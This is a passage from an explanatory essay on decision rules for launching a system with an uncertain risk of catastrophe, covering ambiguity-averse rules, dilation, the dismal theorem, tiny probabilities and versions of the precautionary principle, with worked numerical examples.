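Hurwicz's rule also favors waiting, whatever weight it gives the best case, if people apply it to the expected values. Maximin ranks waiting and abandoning equally, because neither can end below 0 and the rule ignores the likely gain of 9 from waiting. This is a serious defect, since waiting is never worse than abandoning and is better whenever the system is safe.

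People hardly need a special rule in this example. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Waiting meets this standard against both launching and abandoning. Even at a risk of 1 percent, its expected utility is 8.91, compared with 8.90 for launching. If the range began at 0.5 percent, launching would be slightly better at that end. The Gilboa-Schmeidler rule would still favor waiting, but someone using Hurwicz's rule with an *α* above about 97 percent would launch.

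Adding the option to wait was right to change the decision, because waiting was better than the other options. But minimax regret can also change a decision when the added option is one that people would never take. Suppose people can either abandon the project or run a pilot that gains 5 if safe and loses 8 if unsafe. The largest regret is 5 for abandoning and 8 for the pilot, so under minimax regret they should abandon. Now add a full launch that gains 10 if safe and loses 100 if unsafe. The largest regret of abandoning rises to 10, because people could have gained 10, while the pilot's stays at 8. Under minimax regret they should now run the pilot, even though nobody would choose the full launch, because its largest regret is 100.

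Critics call this irrational, since the full launch provides no information about the other two options. Defenders can reply that the rejected options matter to anyone who will have to answer for the decision. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected politicians for this reason. Accountability explains why a politician might use the rule, but it gives no reason to expect better launch decisions.

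### Drawing the range

The Gilboa-Schmeidler rule takes likelihood into account, but its result depends on which probabilities people include. In a choice between launching and abandoning, only the highest risk in the set matters. If the range is 1 to 8 percent, the lowest expected value of launching is 1.2, so people should launch. If one more expert persuades them to extend the range to 10 percent, the lowest value falls to −1 and they should abandon, even if nineteen other experts think the risk is 1 percent.

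A range that is too wide can also prevent people from learning. They normally update the range by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. If the probability that the system is unsafe ranges from 1 to 20 percent and the system passes the earlier imperfect test, the range becomes 0.2 to 5.3 percent. The lowest expected value of launching is then 4.2, so they should launch. But if the range is 0 to 100 percent, people never launch. Bayes' rule cannot lower a probability of 100 percent, so the upper end stays there after any number of passes. If the upper end were 99 percent, five passes would be enough to justify launching.

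The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to this problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. One is to deny that a range of 0 to 100 percent is ever a reasonable state of belief. The other is to discard probabilities under which the observed evidence was extremely unlikely. Either would let people learn, but they would still have to decide which probabilities are too extreme to include.

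### Refusing free information

By Good's theorem, free evidence never makes a Bayesian's decision worse in expectation. Someone who uses a set of probabilities has no such guarantee. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such a person may even pay to avoid evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that the person can be better off ignoring it.

*Can free evidence be bad?* illustrates this with two urns, and the example adapts easily to a launch decision. A system has design X or design Y, with equal probability. One design has a 10 percent risk and the other has none, but nobody knows which design carries the risk. The overall risk is therefore exactly 5 percent, and launching is worth 4.5. A label inside the system shows whether it is X or Y.

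Suppose people read the label and find that the design is X. The risk is now 10 percent if X is the dangerous design and 0 if it isn't, and they have no probability for which is true. The lowest expected value of launching falls to −1, so they abandon the launch under the Gilboa-Schmeidler rule. If the label shows Y, they abandon it for the same reason. Reading the label therefore reduces the value of their best option from 4.5 to 0 whichever design it shows, and they would give up as much as 4.5 to avoid reading it. Statisticians call this widening of a probability into a range "dilation".

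In the same example, people can reverse their own plan. Before reading the label, they would approve a plan to read it and launch anyway, which is also worth 4.5, but after reading it they abandon the launch. A plan to delay a launch and learn more carries the same risk whenever the evidence may be incomplete. Waiting until the full truth is known avoids this risk because no ambiguity remains.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that none of the ways of handling such reversals is rational. People who don't foresee the reversal may pay a little to read the label and then abandon, which leaves them worse off than if they had abandoned at once. People who do foresee it refuse free information. Others could adjust their beliefs after reading the label so that the original plan still looked best. But two people with the same information could then hold different beliefs because they had made different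 plans.

In one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, a person who dislikes ambiguity bets differently depending on whether they have already spent money. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The person can pay 3 to receive 10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person learns this and then bets on black or red for a prize of 10. A person who has paid the 3 and keeps to the original plan bets on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two in three. If the same person hadn't paid, they would bet on black, which has a known chance of one in three. In both cases the person knows the ball isn't yellow when placing the bet, and the only difference is whether they have already spent the 3.

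Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that people who refuse to read the label are not averse to information, because they would read it if they could bind themselves to launch afterwards. Reading it informs them but removes their ability to commit, and they may reasonably value commitment more. In Siniscalchi's view, people cannot have all three of these: complete freedom in their attitude to ambiguity, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that they always want to carry out.

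This makes the refusal understandable, but it doesn't protect a long hold, because evidence may arrive whether people want it or not, and those who made the plan may no longer be in charge.

Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that critics judge consistency against the wrong plan. In Hill's example, the critics assume that an investor in a drug company running a trial expects to hear only whether the drug performed badly, but she may also expect full results or no results. In that case, she never made a plan for the single report the critics consider, so she has not reversed one. Hill proves that people refuse information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive, so the information they refuse was not really free.

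If people do expect only one particular report, Hill's approach requires their initial beliefs to fit that report. In the label example, they would have to start with a range of 0 to 10 percent for the overall risk, and would abandon the launch before reading anything. That removes the reversal but discards their knowledge that the overall risk is exactly 5 percent.

*Can free evidence be bad?* favors a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. Under this rule, people may either launch or abandon after reading the label, so they can follow their plan. The rule sometimes permits them to avoid free evidence but never requires them to. However, it often gives no guidance. For example, with a risk of 1 to 20 percent and no option to wait, it permits both launching and abandoning.

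Elga also objects that such rules can let someone turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet on a coin of unknown bias loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but someone who considers them one at a time may refuse each. Bradley and Steele accept in *Can free evidence be bad?* that a reasonable rule can permit refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require it.

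Bayesians can face these problems too. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require people to refuse free, relevant information if they are unsure whether they will update correctly. Similarly, the decision-makers discussed earlier who might override a failed test can do better without the test. But under ambiguity, people can foresee the trouble even when they are certain to follow their own rules.

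### Robust decision making

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed robust decision making, a method for finding policies that do tolerably well across many models of the future instead of the best policy for one model. Users of the method simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the simulations again. They often measure performance by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future.

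In the standard example, suppose the risk is between 1 and 20 percent, a delay destroys between 10 and 90 percent of the gain, and a tolerable policy must be worth at least 5 units. Launching now meets this standard only if the risk is below about 4.5 percent. Waiting for the truth meets it at every risk in the range if the delay destroys less than 37.5 percent of the gain, and at none if the delay destroys more than 49.5 percent. The planners should therefore find out how much of the gain a delay would destroy, or look for a shorter delay. They can reach this conclusion with only a range for the risk and no other probabilities.

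Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. In an analysis published in 2010, they found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. In the simulations, the agency avoided many of the high-cost outcomes if it could revise its plan as conditions changed, and it avoided more if it also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner.

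Such a result depends on which futures the analysts simulate, so that choice matters as much as the choice of probabilities does in the Gilboa-Schmeidler rule. If nobody has thought of a way the launch could fail, that failure will be missing from every simulation. The water agency could correct its plan for decades as the climate changed, whereas people planning an irreversible launch can revise their policy only until they launch.

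## Small probabilities of catastrophic loss

A launch that could kill a large part of humanity might lose far more than the 100 units of the standard example. With the gain still at 10, the risk threshold falls as the loss grows:

| Loss | Risk threshold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

A larger possible loss requires more evidence of safety, but the amount can still be manageable. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a system must pass the earlier imperfect test once to qualify for launch when the possible loss is 100, four times when it is 10,000, and seven times when it is a million, provided the passes are independent. But if the tests all miss the same kind of failure, and this keeps the risk above 2.4 percent, no number of passes can justify a launch with a possible loss above about 400.

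For any risk *p*, launching is worse than abandoning once the loss exceeds *G* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. At a risk of one in a billion, that threshold is about 10 billion units. If the loss has no limit, no positive risk is acceptable. There is one argument from probability theory and another from economics that some losses are unlimited.

### The ruin argument

Ruin is a loss with no possible recovery, as when a gambler has no money left to bet. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that people should refuse any action that might ruin humanity or the living world, whatever its benefits.

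Averages can mislead about such risks. Suppose a launch has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise destroys the society that attempts it. If many societies each launch once, they gain 9.9 on average, before subtracting what the ruined ones lose. But a society that keeps launching can expect only 99 successes before it is destroyed, so its total expected gain never exceeds 990, however many launches it plans.

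If each launch carries a 1 percent risk of ruin, a society has about a 49 percent chance of surviving 70 launches. If the risk is one in 10,000, its chance of survival falls below half after about 6,900 launches. The reasoning that may make one launch look reasonable would also justify the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

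That conclusion doesn't follow for a single launch, where a 1 percent risk is still 1 percent. But the limit for one launch should depend on how many others people will allow. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving all 70, they must keep each risk below about 0.014 percent. Even an endless series does not make ruin certain if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first launch carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 98 percent.

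Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin has an infinite cost, because they measure harm by the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. Any probability of ruin then outweighs every finite gain. But by the same measure, a benefit that lasted forever, such as the end of a disease, would also be infinite. If humanity's future is very long but finite, the loss is finite too. For example, if that future were worth 10 units a year for a billion years, the threshold for a gain of 10 units would be a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, which is extremely strict but not zero.

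People also have to decide which risks of ruin are genuine. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants, but exclude small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents stay local. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) considered a disaster from modified crops extremely unlikely, since nature has already tried countless mutations. Taleb and colleagues find little reassurance in this record, because natural selection tests changes locally and slowly, while farmers plant a modified crop across whole continents within years.

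### The dismal theorem

An average loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose an unsafe launch has a 1/2 chance of losing 100, a 1/4 chance of losing 200, a 1/8 chance of losing 400, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows how a similar result can arise from ordinary statistics and a common measure of well-being.

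Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let *Y* be its natural logarithm. Each fall of 1 in *Y* cuts consumption by 63 percent. Suppose *Y* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its tails are thin, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks at least exponentially as they become more extreme.

But scientists have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations, *n*, so the probability of a catastrophe is an average over all the widths that the data allow. Very wide curves are unlikely, but they make extreme outcomes so much more probable that they account for most of the average probability of those outcomes. The result is a curve called Student's *t*, which has fat tails. Far from the centre, its height falls only about as fast as 1 ÷ *y*ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where *y* is the distance from the centre and *k* depends on what people knew before the observations.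 More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it fall as fast as an exponential. Past observations include few catastrophes, so they provide little evidence about how likely extreme ones are.

The other half of the theorem concerns marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption. If relative risk aversion is constant at *γ*, marginal utility is *C*^(−γ), which equals e^(−γ*Y*). With a *γ* of 2, each fall of 1 in *Y* makes an extra unit 7.4 times as valuable. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is

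E[*C*^(−γ)] = ∫ e^(−γ*y*) × *f*(*y*) d*y*

where *f* is the probability curve. Suppose that its tail falls as the tenth power of distance. Between 20 and 21 units below the centre, the probability shrinks by a factor of 1.6 while marginal utility grows by a factor of 7.4. Their product keeps growing further out, so the integral is infinite. With a normal curve whose standard deviation is 1, the probability would shrink by a factor of 800 million over the same step, and the integral would be finite.

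Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up nearly all of their consumption to make the worst futures slightly less bad. Weitzman does not recommend this, and instead sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death or the end of civilisation. Suppose that a catastrophe with a 0.5 percent probability would end all life. If society values its survival at 1,000 times annual consumption, it should pay up to 83 percent of its consumption to avoid the risk. At 100 times annual consumption, it should pay up to 33 percent. The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows how to measure.

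### Limits on utility

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose consumption has a fat tail, with a probability density at small levels *c* proportional to *c*ᵏ, so that a larger *k* means a thinner tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates were mostly between 2 and 4. If *k* is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

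These data are weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because other countries could still trade and send aid. Nordhaus also assumes that consumption has a fat-tailed distribution, while Weitzman assumes that its logarithm does. Weitzman's assumption makes near-total collapse more likely. The calculation therefore shows that the infinity depends on the assumptions, but not that Weitzman's assumptions are wrong.

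Nordhaus's objection to the utility function is stronger. Suppose people could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, they should pay even if the chance of collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves this way, and Nordhaus suggests treating the end of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one if marginal utility has a limit. He compares two distributions of future warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C of warming, an extra unit of consumption in his model is worth 10.4 under the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 under the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed value is higher because that distribution gives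 moderate warming a higher probability, and the limit means extreme warming is not much worse than moderate warming. If marginal utility keeps rising until 15°C, the thin-tailed value is 13.0 and the fat-tailed value is 17.0.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that economists can easily remove the infinity but argued that the result then depends on how they do it. The 83 and 33 percent in his model illustrate the problem. Two people can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about a launch because they place different limits on how bad the catastrophe could be.

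### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Even a finite loss can dominate a decision when its probability is extremely small. If a launch has a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 100 trillion units, its expected loss is 100 units, so someone maximizing expected value should not launch, even for a nearly certain gain of 10 units.

The philosopher Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In the St Petersburg game, one of his examples, the prize doubles each time its probability halves. The game has infinite expected value, so someone maximising expected value would pay any price to play, although they would probably win very little. In another example, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands money and promises a fantastic reward. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough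 to give paying the higher expected value. Monton points out that people who accept such offers will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

A cut-off protects them but creates other problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who excludes a possibility no longer cares how its probability changes below the cut-off, or how bad the outcome would be. Small risks can also add up. With a cut-off of one in a million, people could take a one-in-two-million risk of extinction every day, for a total risk of about 1.8 percent over a century.

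Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that the way people describe a risk can also affect whether they ignore it. A launch with a 1 percent risk might fail in 100,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. Someone who checked each way separately against the cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring a fixed share of the most extreme outcomes instead, except to break ties. This avoids the problem, but a tiny change in probability near the cut-off can still outweigh any difference in the size of the harm.

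Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) defends the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. Fanaticism here means preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good to a modest good for certain. Wilkinson argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs, and must either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability decide between them. They may also have to base their choices on events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. For example, if the world's total value has an upper limit, the value of saving more lives depends on how close past lives have brought the world to that limit.

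### Recklessness, timidity or inconsistency

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Their argument applies to losses as well as gains. Suppose one launch has a 10 percent chance of losing 100. A second launch would lose ten times as much, with a probability 0.1 percent lower, at 9.99 percent. The second launch seems clearly worse. After 50,000 such changes in all, the probability of a loss is below one in 10²², while the possible loss has 50,000 more zeros.

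If each launch is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call people who accept this conclusion reckless, because they let a vanishingly small probability of an enormous loss outweigh a 10 percent risk of a smaller one. The word is misleading for losses, since these people would refuse almost any launch with a sufficiently terrible possible outcome. People who reject the conclusion can be timid, which means denying at some step that a vastly larger loss outweighs a slightly lower probability. Their only other option is to deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

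Expected value leads to recklessness without a limit on losses and to timidity with one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially hard to defend. Suppose 10 billion people suffering for a year is close to the limit of badness. In one gamble, a coin toss leads to that outcome on heads and gives one person one enjoyable day on tails. In a second gamble, heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer and tails gives the one person two enjoyable days. Someone who accepts the limit could prefer the second gamble for the sake of the extra day.

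None of the three choices is comfortable, but many launch decisions do not require choosing among them. A 1 percent risk of losing 10,000, for example, has an expected loss of 100, and neither the probability nor the loss is extreme. The dispute matters for cases such as the collider bounds that Kent criticised. Even there, the chance of an error in the safety argument may be much larger than the calculated risk and may exceed any reasonable cut-off.

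### When not launching is also dangerous

The threshold calculation assigns no risk of catastrophe to abandoning the launch. Suppose instead that catastrophe has a probability of *p*₁ if people launch and *p*₀ if they don't. Launching is then worth (1 − *p*₁) × *G* − *p*₁ × *L*, and not launching is worth −*p*₀ × *L*. Launching is better if

(1 − *p*₁) × *G* > (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

With a gain of 10, a loss of 10,000 and a launch risk of 1 percent, the left side is 9.9. People should launch if the risk of not launching is above about 0.9 percent, even though the launch risk is ten times the ordinary threshold. As the loss grows, the gain matters less, and eventually people should choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe. If the loss is infinite, both options have an infinite expected loss, so expected value cannot rank them. A rule against taking any risk of ruin also fails,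 because both options carry some risk.

An existing danger counts in favor of a launch only to the extent that the launch would reduce it. Suppose humanity faces a 2 percent risk of a catastrophic pandemic, and a launch would add an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If the launch does nothing about pandemics, it raises the total risk from 2 to 2.98 percent. If it halves the pandemic risk, the total is 1.99 percent, and launching is slightly safer. Nordhaus makes a related point about the dismal theorem, which includes no policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their consequences, however terrible, would not affect which policy is best.

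Taleb and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. They call the argument that modified crops could prevent famine deceitful, and liken it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that famine has other remedies, and by their definition it is a local harm, not ruin. But this reply fails when abandoning a launch could also lead to ruin. For such cases, they warn that new interventions often create dangers nobody foresaw, and that removing the cause of a threat is usually wiser than adding something to counter it. Their warning is a good reason to raise the estimate of *p*₁, but not to set *p*₀ to zero.

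Weitzman asks how people should compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as geoengineering, and says he doesn't know. Uncertainty about both risks doesn't show which choice is safer. If the risk of catastrophe from launching and the risk from not launching could each be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent, launching could be up to 1.5 percentage points more dangerous or up to 1.5 points safer. People also can't give every possible catastrophe absolute priority. Pindyck imagines 12 threats, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of national income if it were the only one. Spending that much on all 12 would take 120 percent of national income.

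For a temporary hold, *p*₀ includes both the danger during the delay and the risk of any later launch. Binder's condition balances these two risks. Abandoning the launch leaves people exposed to any danger that only the launch could remove, for as long as that danger lasts.

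## Precautionary principles as decision rules

Treaties and laws about uncertain dangers often rely on a precautionary principle, commonly summarized as "better safe than sorry", and seldom set a risk threshold or put a value on human survival. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) identifies the Vienna Convention of 1985, on protecting the ozone layer, as the first international agreement to mention such a principle explicitly. Governments acted then because the damage, although uncertain, might be severe and irreversible. Officials and philosophers have since written many versions of the principle, and people who follow different versions can reach opposite decisions about the same launch.

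### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under this version, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The decision process must be open and democratic and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

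The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes such principles as a "tripod" of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. If the possible harm is bad enough and the evidence for it is strong enough, people should take the precaution. Changing any of the three parts produces a different principle. The last two rows are examples from Steel:

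| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Ban | Irreversible harm | Harm is possible | Ban the activity |
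| Substitution | Irreversible harm | Some scientific evidence | Use an alternative if feasible |

Versions also differ in strength. Weak versions permit precautions without waiting for proof. Moderate versions, which Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar find most often in legal texts, treat a possible severe harm as a reason for precaution. Strong versions require precautions regardless of their cost or how unlikely the harm is. Shifting the burden of proof goes further still, because it blocks a launch until there is evidence of safety, even if there is no evidence of danger.

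Neither of the two famous wordings determines whether to launch in the standard example at a risk of 5 percent. Under the Rio wording, people may not reject a hold merely because the danger is unproven, but they still must work out whether a hold would be cost-effective. Under the Wingspread wording, they must take some precaution, which could be another test, a staged launch, a hold or abandonment.

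### Trivial or paralysing

Critics argue that every version of the precautionary principle is either trivial or self-defeating. A weak version is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. A strong version is self-defeating because precautions can also cause serious harm, and the principle then forbids them too. Sunstein made this argument widely known in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, and Steel calls it the dilemma objection.

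Pesticides are a common example. They may damage health and the environment, but Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that banning them in developing countries may help malaria spread. A gene drive against mosquitoes presents the same difficulty. Suppose one fits the standard example with a 5 percent risk, but not launching it carries a 3 percent chance of an epidemic that the drive would prevent, also with a loss of 100. Launching has an expected value of 4.5, and not launching has an expected value of −3. The rule "avoid any option with at least a 1 percent chance of losing 100" forbids both options.

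Steel examines several replies to this objection and finds them inadequate. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) discusses one of them, which is to ignore risks below a fixed level of evidence. This removes far-fetched dangers, but the conflict remains whenever the dangers of acting and of refraining are both above that level, as they are for the gene drive.

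Another reply, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precaution always concerns a particular danger. Surgeons who give patients antibiotics take a precaution against infection, even if the drugs also encourage resistant bacteria. Steel answers that people have no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision.

Some defenders argue instead that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel points out that this argument fails for regulation, because a government that imposes a rule is also acting and may cause harm. The argument works better for a developer deciding whether to launch its own system, because holding back causes no new harm. Even then, anyone who accepts it must explain how many preventable deaths the distinction can outweigh.

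A rule against waiting for proof of harm is less trivial than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Few people would defend waiting for proof in the abstract, but the rule would still have changed such decisions. It would not have determined which precaution to take.

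### Gardiner's limits on maximin

Gardiner's repair, published in 2006, restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

Gardiner's principle gives no answer in the standard example because the 5 percent risk is a known, reliable probability. If nobody could estimate the risk, the answer would depend on what the 10 units were. People might care little about a slightly more convenient product, in which case the principle would rule out launching. They would care a great deal about a cure for a common disease, so the principle would again give no answer. Even where maximin rules out launching, it ranks holding and abandoning equally. The principle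 does not apply to the gene drive because no option guarantees an acceptable minimum.

Gardiner's principle therefore avoids paralysis by not applying to hard cases. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision easy. Many rules that normally conflict would all support a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so such cases don't show what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. Gardiner could answer that the conditions at least identify what people disagree about. He thinks people who argue about climate policy are mostly arguing about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

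Scholars also disagree about whether a cautious person should use maximin. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so under maximin people should leave the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so under minimax regret they should treat it. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

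### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel keeps the three parts of the tripod adjustable but restricts how people may combine them. His most basic requirement, the "meta-precautionary principle", is that people should not use uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious environmental threat. This excludes decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, but it doesn't determine which policy to choose.

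The precaution must also be proportional to the threat, which for Steel means that it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel illustrates consistency with the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the precautionary principle could consistently recommend a preemptive war there, the principle could not justify one.

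In the standard example at a 5 percent risk, a version of the precautionary principle that rules out any option with at least a 1 percent chance of losing 100 excludes launching. It allows both holding until the truth is known and abandoning. Holding is worth 8.55 and abandoning is worth 0, so holding is the efficient choice.

For the gene drive, that version fails the consistency requirement because it rules out both launching and not launching. A version with a 4 percent cut-off passes, because it rules out launching, where the risk is 5 percent, but not refraining, where the risk is 3 percent. People who follow it therefore choose refraining, which is worth −3, over launching, which is worth 4.5. With a 10 percent cut-off, the principle would not rule out launching.

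Consistency therefore prevents paralysis, but the result depends on the cut-off. Steel says this choice should be guided by the details of each case and the requirement that uncertainty not cause endless delay. But if launching and not launching each carried a 5 percent risk of the same loss, no cut-off could favor either, and people would need a different rule.

### Sunstein's narrower principles

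Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but has proposed two narrower ones. Under the one for irreversible harm, people who lack information should be willing to pay for the option of preventing the harm later, which is the reasoning behind option value. In the standard example, at a 5 percent risk, people should hold and be willing to pay up to 4.05 units, the Dixit-Pindyck value, for the option to hold.

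Under the catastrophic-harm version of the precautionary principle, people should take special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because they tend to neglect the expected value of catastrophic losses. One way to apply this version is to count such losses double. That is enough to rule out the standard launch at a 5 percent risk if the only alternative is to abandon it.

Both versions give an answer for the gene drive because they count the harm on each side. With all losses doubled, launching is worth −0.5 and refraining −6, so people should launch. Steel's principle with a 4 percent cut-off gives the opposite answer. Sunstein's versions avoid the dilemma by staying close to cost-benefit analysis and, like it, they require probabilities and a common scale. The principle also doesn't specify how much extra weight catastrophes should get.

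### Peterson's impossibility theorem

Peterson, who had helped answer the five charges in 2002, later concluded that the principle cannot work as a decision rule. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Peterson proved two theorems to show that no version can satisfy certain reasonable requirements when a decision may have "fatal" outcomes, meaning outcomes bad enough to call for precaution. The theorems need no numerical probabilities, only judgments that one outcome is more likely or more desirable than another.

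The more powerful theorem shows that four assumptions contradict each other:

- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other act.
- Trade-offs: some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be exactly balanced by a better chance of a good outcome instead of a mediocre one. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
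- Ordering: people can rank any two acts, and their rankings are transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Dominance: people do not prefer one act to another that has at least as good an outcome in every state.

A numerical example shows where the contradiction comes from. Suppose that a launch can succeed and gain 10, have no effect, or cause a disaster and lose 100. People treat a difference of four percentage points in the risk of disaster as enough to require precaution. They compare five possible launches:

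| Launch | Disaster | Success | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| B | 2% | 60% | 38% |
| C | 3% | 70% | 27% |
| D | 4% | 80% | 16% |
| E | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Each launch has a disaster risk one percentage point higher than the one before and a chance of success ten points higher. Someone who accepts trade-offs can judge that these changes exactly offset each other, as they do in expected value, which is 4 for every launch. If A is as good as B, B as good as C and so on, then by transitivity A is as good as E. But E is four points more likely to end in disaster, so by the precaution assumption A is better than E.

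The general proof has the same structure. Each step in a series adds a risk that is too small to trigger precaution and is balanced by a benefit, but together the steps add enough risk to trigger it.

A defender can avoid this conclusion by giving up one of the assumptions. Giving up transitivity is unattractive, because someone with intransitive preferences could exchange A for B, and so on down to E, then pay to get A back and start again. Giving up dominance doesn't help, since the argument above doesn't depend on it. That leaves rejecting trade-offs or accepting that this form of precaution cannot guide choices. Peterson accepted this limit, but allowed that the principle might still guide people's beliefs.

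### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the theorem's logic but rejects its assumptions. He objects mainly to the trade-off condition. The reason to distinguish fatal outcomes from others is that some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits cannot make up for them. Someone who believes this already rejects the trade-off condition, so the theorem does not show that they contradict themselves.

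Boyer-Kassem also objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when people may not have thought of the danger. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer, for example, nobody could have listed that outcome.

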